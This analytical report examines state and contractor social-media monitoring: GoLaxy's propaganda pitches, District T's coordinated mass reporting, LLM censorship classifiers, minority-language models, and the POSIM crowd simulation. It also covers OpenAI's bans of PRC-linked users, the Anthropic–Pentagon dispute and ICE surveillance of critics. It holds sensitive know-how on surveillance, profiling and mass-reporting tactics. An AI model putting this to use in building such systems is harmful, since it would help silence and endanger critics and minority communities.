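In August 2025, the New York Times reported on internal GoLaxy documents describing influence operations on Western social media. They include a pitch to leaders of the academy, apparently from 2020, for a propaganda system called GoPro. The GoLaxy team claimed to collect material from 8 million sources, group it into the day's main political events and identify the people behind them. Its example was Hong Kong's national security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State. From 9.66 million monitored Twitter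 users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong, the system had supposedly picked out more than 3,000 main participants, over 100 opinion leaders and over 20 news organisations. The team said it could then quickly counter what these targets were saying.

A design document explains how an operator would choose such targets. The operator enters keywords, important users, dates, a platform and a region, and receives a list of accounts. The database has fields for each person's real name, email address, birthday and location, as well as follower numbers and the previous day's activity. The design divides topics more finely for media and "key" accounts than for ordinary ones. A monitoring office would use much of this information to find out who is spreading a complaint, and here propagandists would also use the list to decide whom to answer.

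The pitch next suggests basing the messages on errors in the targets' arguments and disagreements on their own side. Its example is quoting Elon Musk's remarks about China's handling of the pandemic against Western critics. Software would help write the text and turn one article into several versions with the same meaning. Automated accounts would then post these versions, comment and repost.

Buyers inside China also use monitoring to find people who can influence others. The office running Beijing's international horticultural exhibition told its contractor to build contacts with opinion leaders and be ready to name at least 20 who could help guide discussion in a crisis. In 2017 Xinhua, the state news agency, sought a database that would rank foreign opinion leaders by influence and track what they said about China. The agency hoped to gain "a certain degree of control" over foreign social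 media by influencing these leaders.

GoLaxy's figures warrant caution. In another version of the pitch, the same 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders come only from the 180,000 Hong Kong users and concern only the security law. In that version, the team also admitted that it had only a few hundred human-like automated accounts and that the system did not yet meet the state's needs. A sales plan for 2020 set a target of 42 million yuan for five security salespeople, three of whom the company had not yet hired.

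Ohlberg also reports that GoLaxy struggled to create fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Researchers who examined its fake accounts found that they were at an early stage and apparently not yet running sophisticated campaigns. The company has since claimed that adding models from the Chinese AI firm DeepSeek made its monitoring more effective. Generative AI may also help it write in foreign languages, since staff with that skill are scarce.

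### Reasons to raise the alarm

Contractors have reasons to exaggerate trouble. If the Beijing Traffic Police expect 10 to 15 sensitive bulletins a day, a contractor may fill the quota on a quiet day with posts it would otherwise leave out. Public Opinion Assistant sells extra emergency services for dates likely to cause unrest, so it can earn more from worried customers. Vendors, like officials, also have more to lose from missing a scandal than from raising a false alarm. These are inferences from how vendors sell their services. To show that vendors exaggerate, a researcher would need to compare their bulletins with the original posts and with later events.

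The buyers are just as afraid of missing something. In District T, the worst outcome for staff was that a superior noticed a post before they did. Staff who relied on tips from above looked incompetent, so the office valued a private supplier that could warn it first. But the police and the platforms had usually dealt with highly sensitive posts already, which left the office looking for trivial ones. Its staff reported videos of teenagers smoking at school because these might harm the district's image.

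Officials can also use such warnings to hide problems from their superiors. ChinaFile notes that the political system rewards officials who keep bad news from reaching Beijing, though a failed cover-up can end a career. If a county finds a complaint within minutes and gets it removed, Beijing may never see it. This weakens the argument that open complaints on Weibo help the central government supervise local officials.

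Local leaders' vanity can also take priority. When people across several platforms mocked the new mayor's taste in clothes, the city's propaganda chief called the District T office and demanded action. The director told everyone to put aside other work, report the posts and send him figures within half an hour. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither the national regulator nor the platforms cared about a local official's image.

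Other services make concealment harder. Xinhua's data company offers local officials a channel for reporting major incidents directly to the central authorities, and Warming wrote its report on Li for central officials. Local offices also sometimes deal with the cause of a complaint. Zhang and colleagues describe cases such as river pollution, noise at night and factory disputes, in which the office may either fix the problem or persuade the person complaining to keep quiet. Persuasion may be easier for an official who mainly needs the complaints to stop.

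### Who answers for a mistake?

Contractors make it harder for a person whose post disappears to find out who was responsible. Local governments can delete material only from websites they manage. Hou's interviewees said officials got around this limit by paying technology companies, which asked their contacts among the editors of popular websites to remove posts. After the central government banned paid deletion in 2015, it became popular to flood websites carrying criticism with artificial traffic until they stopped working. Technology companies did not put this service in their contracts, but their salespeople could give a client an attacker's contact details.

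Software like Eagle makes mistakes even harder to notice. Jeffrey Knockel of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told ChinaFile that such software hides a post by promoting others, so the author may not realise it has been censored. The operator can then plausibly deny having made a mistake. An author who suspected censorship would also have trouble getting the records, since some contractors must sign confidentiality agreements and Gansu's provincial government described its monitoring system as top secret.

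Zhang and colleagues argue that higher and lower levels of government tolerate such unofficial methods partly because they can deny responsibility if something goes wrong. Hou adds in *Outsourced Authoritarianism* that frontline workers face pressure from both the state and the market. An analyst who thinks a complaint is harmless therefore risks displeasing both the client and the employer. The courts seem unlikely to help, since Beijing's High People's Court wanted to buy thousands of fake accounts for its own commenters.

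### Fragmented systems that can still silence people

Outsourced monitoring remains fragmented. About 40 Party and state offices in Beijing have each sought their own monitoring, and the political scientist Christian Göbel told ChinaFile that government offices rarely share data. Officials compete for promotion, so a propaganda department has little reason to help the police. Many "smart" commenting systems also need a lot of human work. Ohlberg cites a Beijing Wisdom Star product whose main features monitor staff, simplify their tasks and evaluate their performance.

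Ong rates outsourcing more highly, concluding from the size of the industry that it has been a success. She argues that surveillance is becoming more precise and that the state can now stop many outbreaks of dissent before they start. She writes that the state could respond to the blank-paper protests without shutting down the whole internet.

Sales are weak evidence that monitoring software works. An office may buy poor software because the 2016 notice requires monitoring, or because its director fears blame for a missed post. Showing that the software prevents protests would require comparing similar places with and without it. The industry also did not stop the blank-paper protests from spreading.

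But a system that forecasts badly can still be good at removing complaints. In District T the software only found the posts. To get them removed, the office relied on about 100 people, most of them borrowed from other government offices without extra pay. They used their own phones and social media accounts to report a post to the platform within minutes of one another, often giving whatever reason was convenient. The platforms didn't know that these people worked for the government, so they treated the flood of reports as coming from ordinary users.

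According to the office, the group reported 301 posts in one week and the platforms removed 286 (95%). The office did not count how many of those posts were true. The targets included newlyweds who complained about housing prices.

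## Language models as monitors: minority languages and foreign platforms

The District T office found complaints with a list of keywords, which somebody had to update whenever people invented a new pun. With an LLM, the office could describe what it wanted, such as "posts that seem to thank a hospital but are really complaints". The model could then find the post by the woman whose father spent six hours in a corridor, even if she used a local nickname for the hospital.

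### Instructions instead of keywords

Leaked files show what such instructions look like. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the total at 133,000 items. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) examines a small part of them.

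Each item pairs an article with the same instruction for the model, which is to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories for use in public-opinion monitoring services. The model returns its answer in a format that other software can read. Some categories, such as culture and sports, are harmless. The three with the highest priority are military matters, social developments and current affairs. The social category covers emergencies and disputes over livelihoods. The articles include advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge.

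The model apparently sorted articles by subject without assessing their reliability, so a true report of a detention and an invented one would get the same label. The sorting was also sometimes inconsistent, with stories about officials sentenced for corruption placed in two different categories.

Nobody has established who made the collection. China Media Project could not confirm that it came from Baidu, although its article later treats Baidu as the likely user. The collection's purpose is also unclear. The labels might have gone straight to a monitoring service, or they might have been used to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. The files show that somebody was preparing to use LLMs for monitoring, but not that any official acted on the results.

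Newer systems screen images, audio, video and live streams as well as text. *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), describes one such service from Baidu. Users who repeatedly break its rules accumulate a risk score, and Tencent, the company behind WeChat, sells a similar product with escalating penalties. If the software misjudges one post, it could therefore treat the same person's next post more harshly.

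LLMs could reduce some mistakes by interpreting messages more accurately. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result, which suggests that a filter was matching the words. Such a filter would also block a chat about a fantasy novel whose hero wants to live forever. An LLM could allow that chat and still detect the joke, even if the joke didn't use the word "immortality". Greater accuracy would help people whom the censors had no interest in, but it would also make it harder for critics to avoid detection.

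LLMs can also draft the reports that officials receive. Eefung, the Hunan company behind the Eagle software, sells a report-writing system and claims it makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. Ryan and colleagues repeat this claim without testing it. Faster writing doesn't make a report more accurate, and it may give analysts less reason to read the original posts.

### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

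Chinese companies have had little commercial reason to build good models for minority languages. By official figures, China's 1.4 billion people include about 12 million Uyghurs, roughly 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians, and 1.7 million Koreans. Not all members of these groups use their group's language. Ryan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages poorly, so millions of people can post things that Chinese-language censorship systems cannot filter.

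The state is paying to close this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a research centre at Minzu University of China in Beijing, called the National Key Laboratory of Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance. The laboratory develops LLMs in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and one of its main research areas is using them to analyse public opinion in minority communities. On its website, the laboratory justifies this work by claiming that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity.

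The laboratory's researchers collect online material, group it by subject, and extract meaning and emotion from text, pictures, emoticons and video. They want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would combine monitoring, analysis, early warning and decision-making. The descriptions that Ryan and colleagues quote do not define "sensitive" information in a way that distinguishes a call for violence from a complaint about the closure of a Tibetan-language school.

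The laboratory says the same research also covers countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure and trade. Many of the languages are also spoken outside China. Kazakhstan has about 13 million Kazakh speakers, compared with almost 2 million in China, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. In 2022 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence complained that language barriers held back counterterrorism, stability maintenance and the analysis of public opinion in neighbouring countries.

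This is good evidence of the laboratory's aims, but Ryan and colleagues identify no police force or other agency that uses the platform. The website still describes it as something the researchers "will" build. Other evidence shows that minority-language models exist, but not what they are used for. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch advertised for help moving a Tibetan LLM to Huawei servers. DeepSeek has launched a government service for the border city of Khorgos that answers questions in Uyghur, Kazakh, Russian and Chinese.

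A service like the one in Khorgos could help a Uyghur farmer who needs to report a flood and doesn't write Chinese well. But a model that can interpret the farmer's report can also interpret a complaint to a cousin about the police. In Xinjiang, where authorities have detained Uyghurs arbitrarily and on a large scale, a misread joke could lead to detention rather than just a deleted post. Minority languages such as Uyghur also have less text for training and testing, so mistakes are likely to be more common, and few senior officials could check a translation.

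### What banned users asked ChatGPT to do

Evidence about monitoring on foreign platforms comes partly from OpenAI. The company doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, but people there reach it through virtual private networks, and OpenAI has published several cases of users it banned. It chooses which cases to publish and sees only what people type into its own products. It also has an interest in how the cases are perceived, since it presents the bans as part of a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments.

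OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"*, first published in February 2025, concerns a group of accounts that wrote in Chinese during mainland business hours and used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". This tool would supposedly collect posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and look especially for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China. According to the pitches, its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

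One of the accounts also used ChatGPT to debug and modify the tool's code. The code mostly referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that anyone can download, for the analysis. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and could not verify the pitches or tell whether anyone had used the code.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", purportedly for a government client. The probe would scan six foreign platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This model would monitor travel rather than speech, comparing transport bookings with police records to warn of journeys by people classed as Uyghur-related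 and high-risk, a category left undefined.

Neither user had ChatGPT do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government agency used either tool. Other users asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the source of the funding or the organisers' names. OpenAI thinks these users were individuals using ChatGPT for their work, not institutions adopting it on a large scale.

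OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most detailed case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to help polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, but it had attracted almost no attention, and no version of one YouTube video had more than four views.

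The same user had ChatGPT edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and teams there had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. The reports described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. OpenAI could not confirm that the models were used in this way.

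Some of the methods resembled those of District T. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then reported his replies to X thousands of times. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the reports, but X had restricted his account by late November. If the claim is true, a method for removing complaints about a Chinese district also worked against a critic on an American platform. Posting was less effective, according to the user's own figures. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

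OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (June 2026) describes a group of users who asked for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, school bullying, petitioning, incidents involving the police and crowds in Shanghai. They also asked for ideas for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send risk notifications. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but offered no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI thought the users' vocabulary suggested public security work but could not establish where they worked. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a second group, who probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Such a company would fit the contracting industry that ChinaFile documented.

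### The people who still read the posts

Chinese companies still hire people to review content. Ryan and colleagues studied a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025. Most positions required a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about $420 to $840) a month. Employers also wanted "political acumen" and a strong sense of which news might be sensitive.

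Many reviewers also help to improve the software that does the first round of checking. The advertisements ask them to report its false positives and false negatives and to point out new slang or coded references. At Baidu, the software sorts items by risk, and human reviewers handle satire, coded speech and posts that depend on context. Their decisions are then used to train the software, so once a reviewer has recognised a new joke about Xi, the software may recognise it next time.

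Some employers advertised for reviewers who knew Uyghur, Tibetan or a foreign language. This suggests that software had not replaced human readers of these languages in 2025, regardless of what the Minzu laboratory hoped to build. The sample can't show whether companies employed fewer reviewers than before, because Ryan and colleagues have no earlier sample for comparison. The advertisements also describe the job employers had in mind, which may differ from the work reviewers do.

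Law sees the continuing need for reviewers as a weakness. During unrest, people invent new slogans and post more of them, so the software makes more mistakes just as the reviewers become overworked. He adds that nobody knows whether AI has made stability maintenance much cheaper. A Taiwanese institute he cites put the 2019 cost of this work at 1,331.7 billion yuan, more than China's official military budget.

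A human reviewer may not protect the person who wrote the post. A poorly paid graduate with a long queue has little reason to overrule the software, especially if the employer punishes missed posts more than wrongful deletions. According to Ryan and colleagues, users generally don't know how platforms reach these decisions and have no formal way to appeal.

### Testing responses on simulated people

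LLMs can also simulate the public. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, March 2026) describes a simulation of Weibo in which officials could test a response before using it on real people. The researchers work at the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, and a national defence science fund paid for the project.

Each simulated user starts as a copy of a real one. An LLM uses the person's profile and earlier posts to describe who they are, what they think of the event and what psychological type they belong to. The types include "cathartic venting" and "anti-authority resentment". Another type, curiosity-seeking, includes the belief that "the more information is suppressed, the more it deserves investigation". POSIM places this among the traits meant to represent users' irrational side, though many people would consider it a reasonable response to censorship.

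When a simulated user becomes active, it receives a feed of posts, and the LLM works in three steps. It updates the user's beliefs, chooses a motive such as venting or seeking justice, and decides whether to like, repost or write something. Six emotions, each measured from 0 to 1, fade with time and spread between users:

new emotion = (1 − ρ) × own emotion + ρ × neighbours' average emotion

With ρ at 0.2, a user whose anger is 0.3 and whose neighbours average 0.8 moves up to 0.4.

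A separate formula, called a Hawkes process, decides how many users are active at any time:

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ α · e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the normal level of activity, and each earlier event at time tᵢ adds a burst of size α that fades at rate β. A news report causes a larger, slower-fading burst than a user's post.

In one of three checks on the simulation, Zhang and colleagues had another LLM grade whether 500 individual users behaved sensibly over 12 rounds. POSIM scored 4.64 out of 5 for a coherent chain from belief to action, compared with 3.09 when the same model did all three steps at once. But the grading rewarded a complete chain of reasoning, which the three-step design was built to produce.

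They then checked whether the simulated crowd behaved as social science predicts. Anger spread from user to user, for example, and most posts reached few people while a handful went viral. The spread of anger is weak evidence, because the formula above makes emotions spread.

The last check compared the simulation with real posts about three controversies: a public figure's expensive earrings, a harassment case at Wuhan University's library, and an accusation that the restaurant chain Xibei served pre-made food. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real activity over time, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simple model has no LLM and picks each user's actions at random, weighted by how often that user took each action in the past.

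| Event | Real users copied | Simple model | POSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 1,530 | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| Wuhan University library | 1,843 | 0.681 | 0.750 |
| Xibei restaurants | 1,987 | 0.664 | 0.727 |

The LLM improved the timing only slightly, and hardly at all for the earrings event. When the researchers replaced the Hawkes process with a constant level of activity, the correlation for that event fell from 0.809 to 0.235. They also fed in outside events, such as new revelations and official statements, from a timetable prepared in advance, which an office in the middle of a scandal would not have. POSIM did better at reproducing what people wrote, including the balance of rational and irrational comments, but this too was a reconstruction of past events, not a forecast.

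The researchers then used the simulation to test ways of calming users. In the earrings case, 84.4% of emotions were negative without any intervention. Making every simulated user more rational reduced this to 57.1%. Making every user more empathetic raised it to 87.8%, which Zhang and colleagues call the "empathy paradox", though the increase was small and the published results include no margin of error for it. Empathy helped when fewer users received it, and at 30% of users the figure fell to 79.4%.

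No government could run this experiment on real people, because the researchers directly rewrote the simulated users' beliefs. A sympathetic statement from an official may make readers more empathetic, or it may just annoy them. The validation doesn't show which would happen, because it tested only whether POSIM could reproduce past events, not whether it could predict the effect of a different action.

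A second experiment, closer to a real decision, varied Xibei's response to the accusations. It found less negative emotion when the company talked with customers (74.4%) or apologised early (74.9%) than when it stayed silent (83.1%). This is sensible advice that a county hospital might do well to follow. But the same software can simulate restrictions on how far a post spreads, and these might reduce negative emotion just as well. The simulation also requires psychological profiles of real people, 5,360 across the three events, who posted about earrings or restaurant food and probably did not know they would be simulated.

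### What a refusal achieves

POSIM runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't see what users ask or stop them from using it. The code for Peer Review referred to a similar model from Meta. Sorting posts by subject or mood is fairly easy for an LLM, so a monitoring office doesn't need the most capable one. If OpenAI refuses to help, the office can probably do most of the work without it.

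The Takaichi campaign is the clearest example, because it apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. The refusal was also incomplete, since ChatGPT went on to edit the same user's status reports. The advice on data storage in the June case shows a related difficulty, which is that a request to organise a database looks the same whether the database holds restaurant reviews or posts by "key persons". Often the only evidence of the purpose is a few sentences that the user can leave out next time.

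Refusals still hinder users. Chinese operators kept returning to ChatGPT through virtual private networks although they had Chinese models available, which suggests that they found ChatGPT better or more convenient for some tasks. OpenAI says it does not know why they chose it. A refusal may matter more in languages that open models handle poorly, which in 2025 included Uyghur and Tibetan.

Bans also make it harder for the public to learn about these operations. The public knows about the Qianyue tool and the "cyber special operations" only because their operators used a service whose owner could read their requests. Once the operators move to a model on their own computers, nobody outside can watch them. OpenAI did at least publish its findings before losing sight of them, which gave dissidents and platforms a chance to recognise the methods.

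Chinese developers have to build refusals into their models too, but the national standard for generative AI requires refusals mainly for content that the state forbids. A Chinese model could therefore refuse to discuss a protest with a citizen but still help the police find people who attended it.

### Usage policies and the Pentagon dispute

American developers forbid some uses in their policies and contracts, and what is banned depends on the exact wording. When OpenAI banned the Peer Review accounts, Axios quoted a policy against using AI for "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals". The word "unauthorized" leaves open who can give permission. A police chief could authorise monitoring of the force's critics, although OpenAI evidently didn't accept a Chinese agency's approval as sufficient. The rule against monitoring individuals may also not cover aggregate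 monitoring, such as a weekly count of complaints about hospitals.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set different limits in its dealings with the US Defense Department. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that the company would let Claude help the military fight wars, but not conduct mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human involvement. OpenAI's wording applies to people of any nationality but makes an exception for authorised monitoring. Anthropic's surveillance limit, as reported, has no such exception, but it covers only mass surveillance of Americans, so it would not protect a Uyghur exile in Turkey.

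The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. On 27 August 2026, the federal judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the label was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She found no credible threat behind it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, and concluded that the department was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the administration's position.

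Her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. But the department could not order other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting. The court found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Appeals from California go to a different court, so the decision did not directly overturn Lin's ruling in Anthropic's favor. The company was considering what to do next.

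The dispute shows that refusing a government carries a risk OpenAI did not face from the Chinese users it banned. A banned user in Shanghai can switch to Qwen, but the Pentagon can switch suppliers and also try to damage the company's other business. A smaller developer might give in at the first threat. Without such a limit in the contract, only the law restricts what an agency may do with the model, and American law lets agencies read a great deal of what people post in public.

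## Immigration enforcement and police monitoring in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, pays contractors to look for threats against its staff on social media and has also asked them to report criticism. The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, described the programme in an investigation published on 1 December 2026. A May 2025 work statement called for real-time monitoring of "all social media activities" on nine platforms and daily summaries of negative references to ICE, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, adds that contractors may use facial recognition, look for deleted posts and write psychological profiles.

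ICE says the programme is meant to protect its employees, buildings and operations. It predates the current administration. ICE published a nearly identical request in 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with the firm Barbaricum, according to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025).

### What ICE asked for

In the request that preceded the May 2025 version, ICE asked for a report by 11 a.m. every day, even when there was nothing to report. It wanted the report to include the number of threats against senior leaders, other employees and facilities and, separately, the total number of negative references to ICE. The agency therefore distinguished criticism from threats, but wanted both in the same report.

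The contractor also had to label sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, which is a poor way to find threats. "I hope your conscience keeps you awake" is negative but harmless, while "See you at your house tonight, director" could be a threat but contains no negative words.

Once a contractor had identified a threat, ICE could ask it to deliver a file on the person within 24 hours. The file would contain their full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal record, where available. If the identification was incomplete, the contractor could add possible relatives and associates. It would also search the person's earlier posts for a "proclivity for violence". Signs of this included "empathy" with a group that has violent tendencies. Someone who expressed sympathy for a protest movement after a few of its members had thrown bottles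 might meet that description.

Contractors could read only public material and could not interact with the people who had posted it. But ICE also wanted them to find out which websites a person had visited before making a threat, and public posts would rarely show this.

YAC News reports that ICE's privacy assessment of August 2025 describes a narrower search, in which every tool in the programme looks for keywords related to threats. If so, the count of negative references covers only posts containing those words and is a poor measure of public opinion of ICE. If the contractors search more widely to get a better count, the assessment understates what they collect.

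### What it bought and uses

In September 2025 ICE hired Amivero, a small firm in Virginia. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, lists the order as worth up to $8.2 million over three years, with an estimated 16 full-time staff. The first year ends in September 2026. Sixteen people cannot read everything posted on nine platforms, so software presumably selects the posts they see.

ICE also bought licences for Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform used by the Pentagon and the Israeli military. It bought them through the reseller Carahsoft under a five-year, $5.7 million contract, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). Zignal advertises that its software analyses more than 8 billion posts a day. ICE bought the licences separately from the Amivero order, so they are not evidence that Zignal's software identified the critics whom ICE agents later visited.

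A third project has a different purpose. ICE's *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025) sets out requirements, drafted in October 2025, for contractors who would use social media and other sources to find people for deportation. The two purposes can overlap. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, describes how ICE used social media to follow the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, and used what it found to locate members for arrest.

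The threat-monitoring programme was running by August 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported on it. Contractors were sending daily reports and files on individuals to ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility. Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*, which summarises the Journal's findings, adds that Amivero had subcontracted the work to the consulting firm Guidehouse. HigherGov's record from October 2025 shows no subcontracts, so someone checking it to find out who held a file on them would not have learned of Guidehouse.

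The Office of Professional Responsibility normally investigates misconduct by ICE employees. An accusation of brutality against an agent may therefore go to an office that also collects criticism of ICE. Similarly, the proposed Chinese warning system would send a rape allegation against an officer to police public-relations staff.

### Agents at the door

The documented consequences range from a request for an account holder's name to a visit from federal agents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, has sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify anonymous critics, according to the Journal. Many were administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. One set concerned 11 Reddit accounts that had criticised federal actions. Reddit objected to every request on free-speech grounds, and DHS eventually withdrew them.

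The Journal found ten people who had fought such demands. Judges upheld four subpoenas issued through grand juries, DHS abandoned three cases, and three were still pending. Prosecutors had charged nobody in these cases. These ten people are not a representative sample, and most users probably lack the money or legal help to fight a demand. In one of the lawsuits, a Canadian challenged DHS's demand that Google hand over his personal and location information. DHS issued the demand shortly after he criticised the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minneapolis, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia, which represents him.

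In June 2026 two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes online videos, while she was working at a polling station in New York. Maxwell reports that they gave her a written warning about a post naming Jonathan Ross, the agent who had shot Good, and asked her to delete it. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published Ross's home address, which she denies. The case depends on what the post contained, because publishing an address could put an officer's family in danger, while the name of an officer who has killed someone is a matter of public interest. Gonyea has filed a public records request for the evidence.

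That same month, agents looked for David Streever of Rochester, New York, who had emailed ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, comparing Lyons to a Nazi and predicting that his conscience would torment him. The agents left Streever's wife a notice that he might be violating federal law, and also tried to find him at an airport and a hotel. In the complaint in *Streever v. Mullin* (2026), his lawyers describe agents travelling across the state "armed with dossiers on critics".

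DHS defended the warning notices in court, but its filings showed that it had closed the investigation of Streever at the end of June, according to OPB's *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (2026). On 15 September a federal judge barred the government from threatening him again over the email, according to NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026). Streever wrote directly to Lyons, so ICE did not need social media monitoring to find his message, and his case shows how the office responded to criticism it had already received.

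### Does monitoring prevent violence?

ICE employees face real danger. In September 2025 a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. Talking Points Memo, which is critical of ICE's monitoring programme, acknowledges that some online threats have been serious and led to convictions. An agency would be negligent if it ignored a post that gave an officer's address and a time for an attack.

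DHS's figures don't show how common such posts are. The department reports an 8,000% increase in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office, but it would not give the Monitor the annual count behind this percentage. The rise could be from 2 threats to 162 or from 100 to 8,100. A court declaration gives a more useful figure, which is that ICE's professional-responsibility office investigated at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) between January 2025 and March 2026, or about nine a month.

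Even if the threats are as common as DHS suggests, broad monitoring may not find the people who intend to carry them out. Few angry users attack anyone, so, as with protest organisers, most alerts about potential attackers are likely to be false. Some attackers also leave little public evidence. In the Dallas case, the evidence the FBI released was mostly the gunman's handwritten notes and his searches for information about ICE's movements.

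Official reviews of similar programmes have found little evidence of success. In 2012 a bipartisan Senate investigation examined 13 months of reports from fusion centres, offices where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. It found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the study as outdated and inaccurate. In 2017 the department's inspector general examined pilot projects for screening immigrants' social media and found that DHS had not set criteria for judging whether they worked. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring* criticises officials for describing these programmes to Congress but rarely discussing how effective they are.

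Monitoring may still prevent some attacks. Prevented attacks are hard to count, and agencies may have good reasons to keep the details secret. But ICE could publish yearly totals of the posts its contractors flagged, the people it investigated and the convictions that followed, without naming anyone. Those totals would also show how many investigations led to no conviction.

Part of ICE's request would protect its staff without monitoring critics. Contractors were to search online for officers' addresses, telephone numbers and relatives so that ICE could have this information removed. Removing it makes an attack harder even if the attacker never posts a threat.

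### How Philadelphia police reported on critics of data centres

Police departments also monitor political speech unrelated to their own staff. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent out a bulletin about opposition to AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published its contents in June 2026 in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*.

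The centre's analysts started with news reports and social media posts, which they interpreted as signs of interest from "domestic violent extremists", a police category that in the bulletin ranged from white supremacists to anarchists. They added local information, naming three planned data centres that might attract protests. The centre marked the bulletin "for official use only" and sent it through the national network of fusion centres, which reaches local, state and federal police. This work can be done with a search engine and a word processor, so it does not depend on advanced AI.

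The centre concluded from thin evidence that extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres. Its examples included an unnamed user who had "indicated a desire to 'burn down' data centers", a Facebook meme, and references to the fictional war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The centre admitted that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the Philadelphia area. An officer in another state who reads only the conclusion could easily think the centre knew of a plot.

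A police department has good reason to know where large protests may happen, and a post about burning down a building may deserve a second look. But the bulletin also lists "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists, which is harder to defend. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly, so police using this indicator could treat a noisy but lawful march against a data centre as evidence of extremism.

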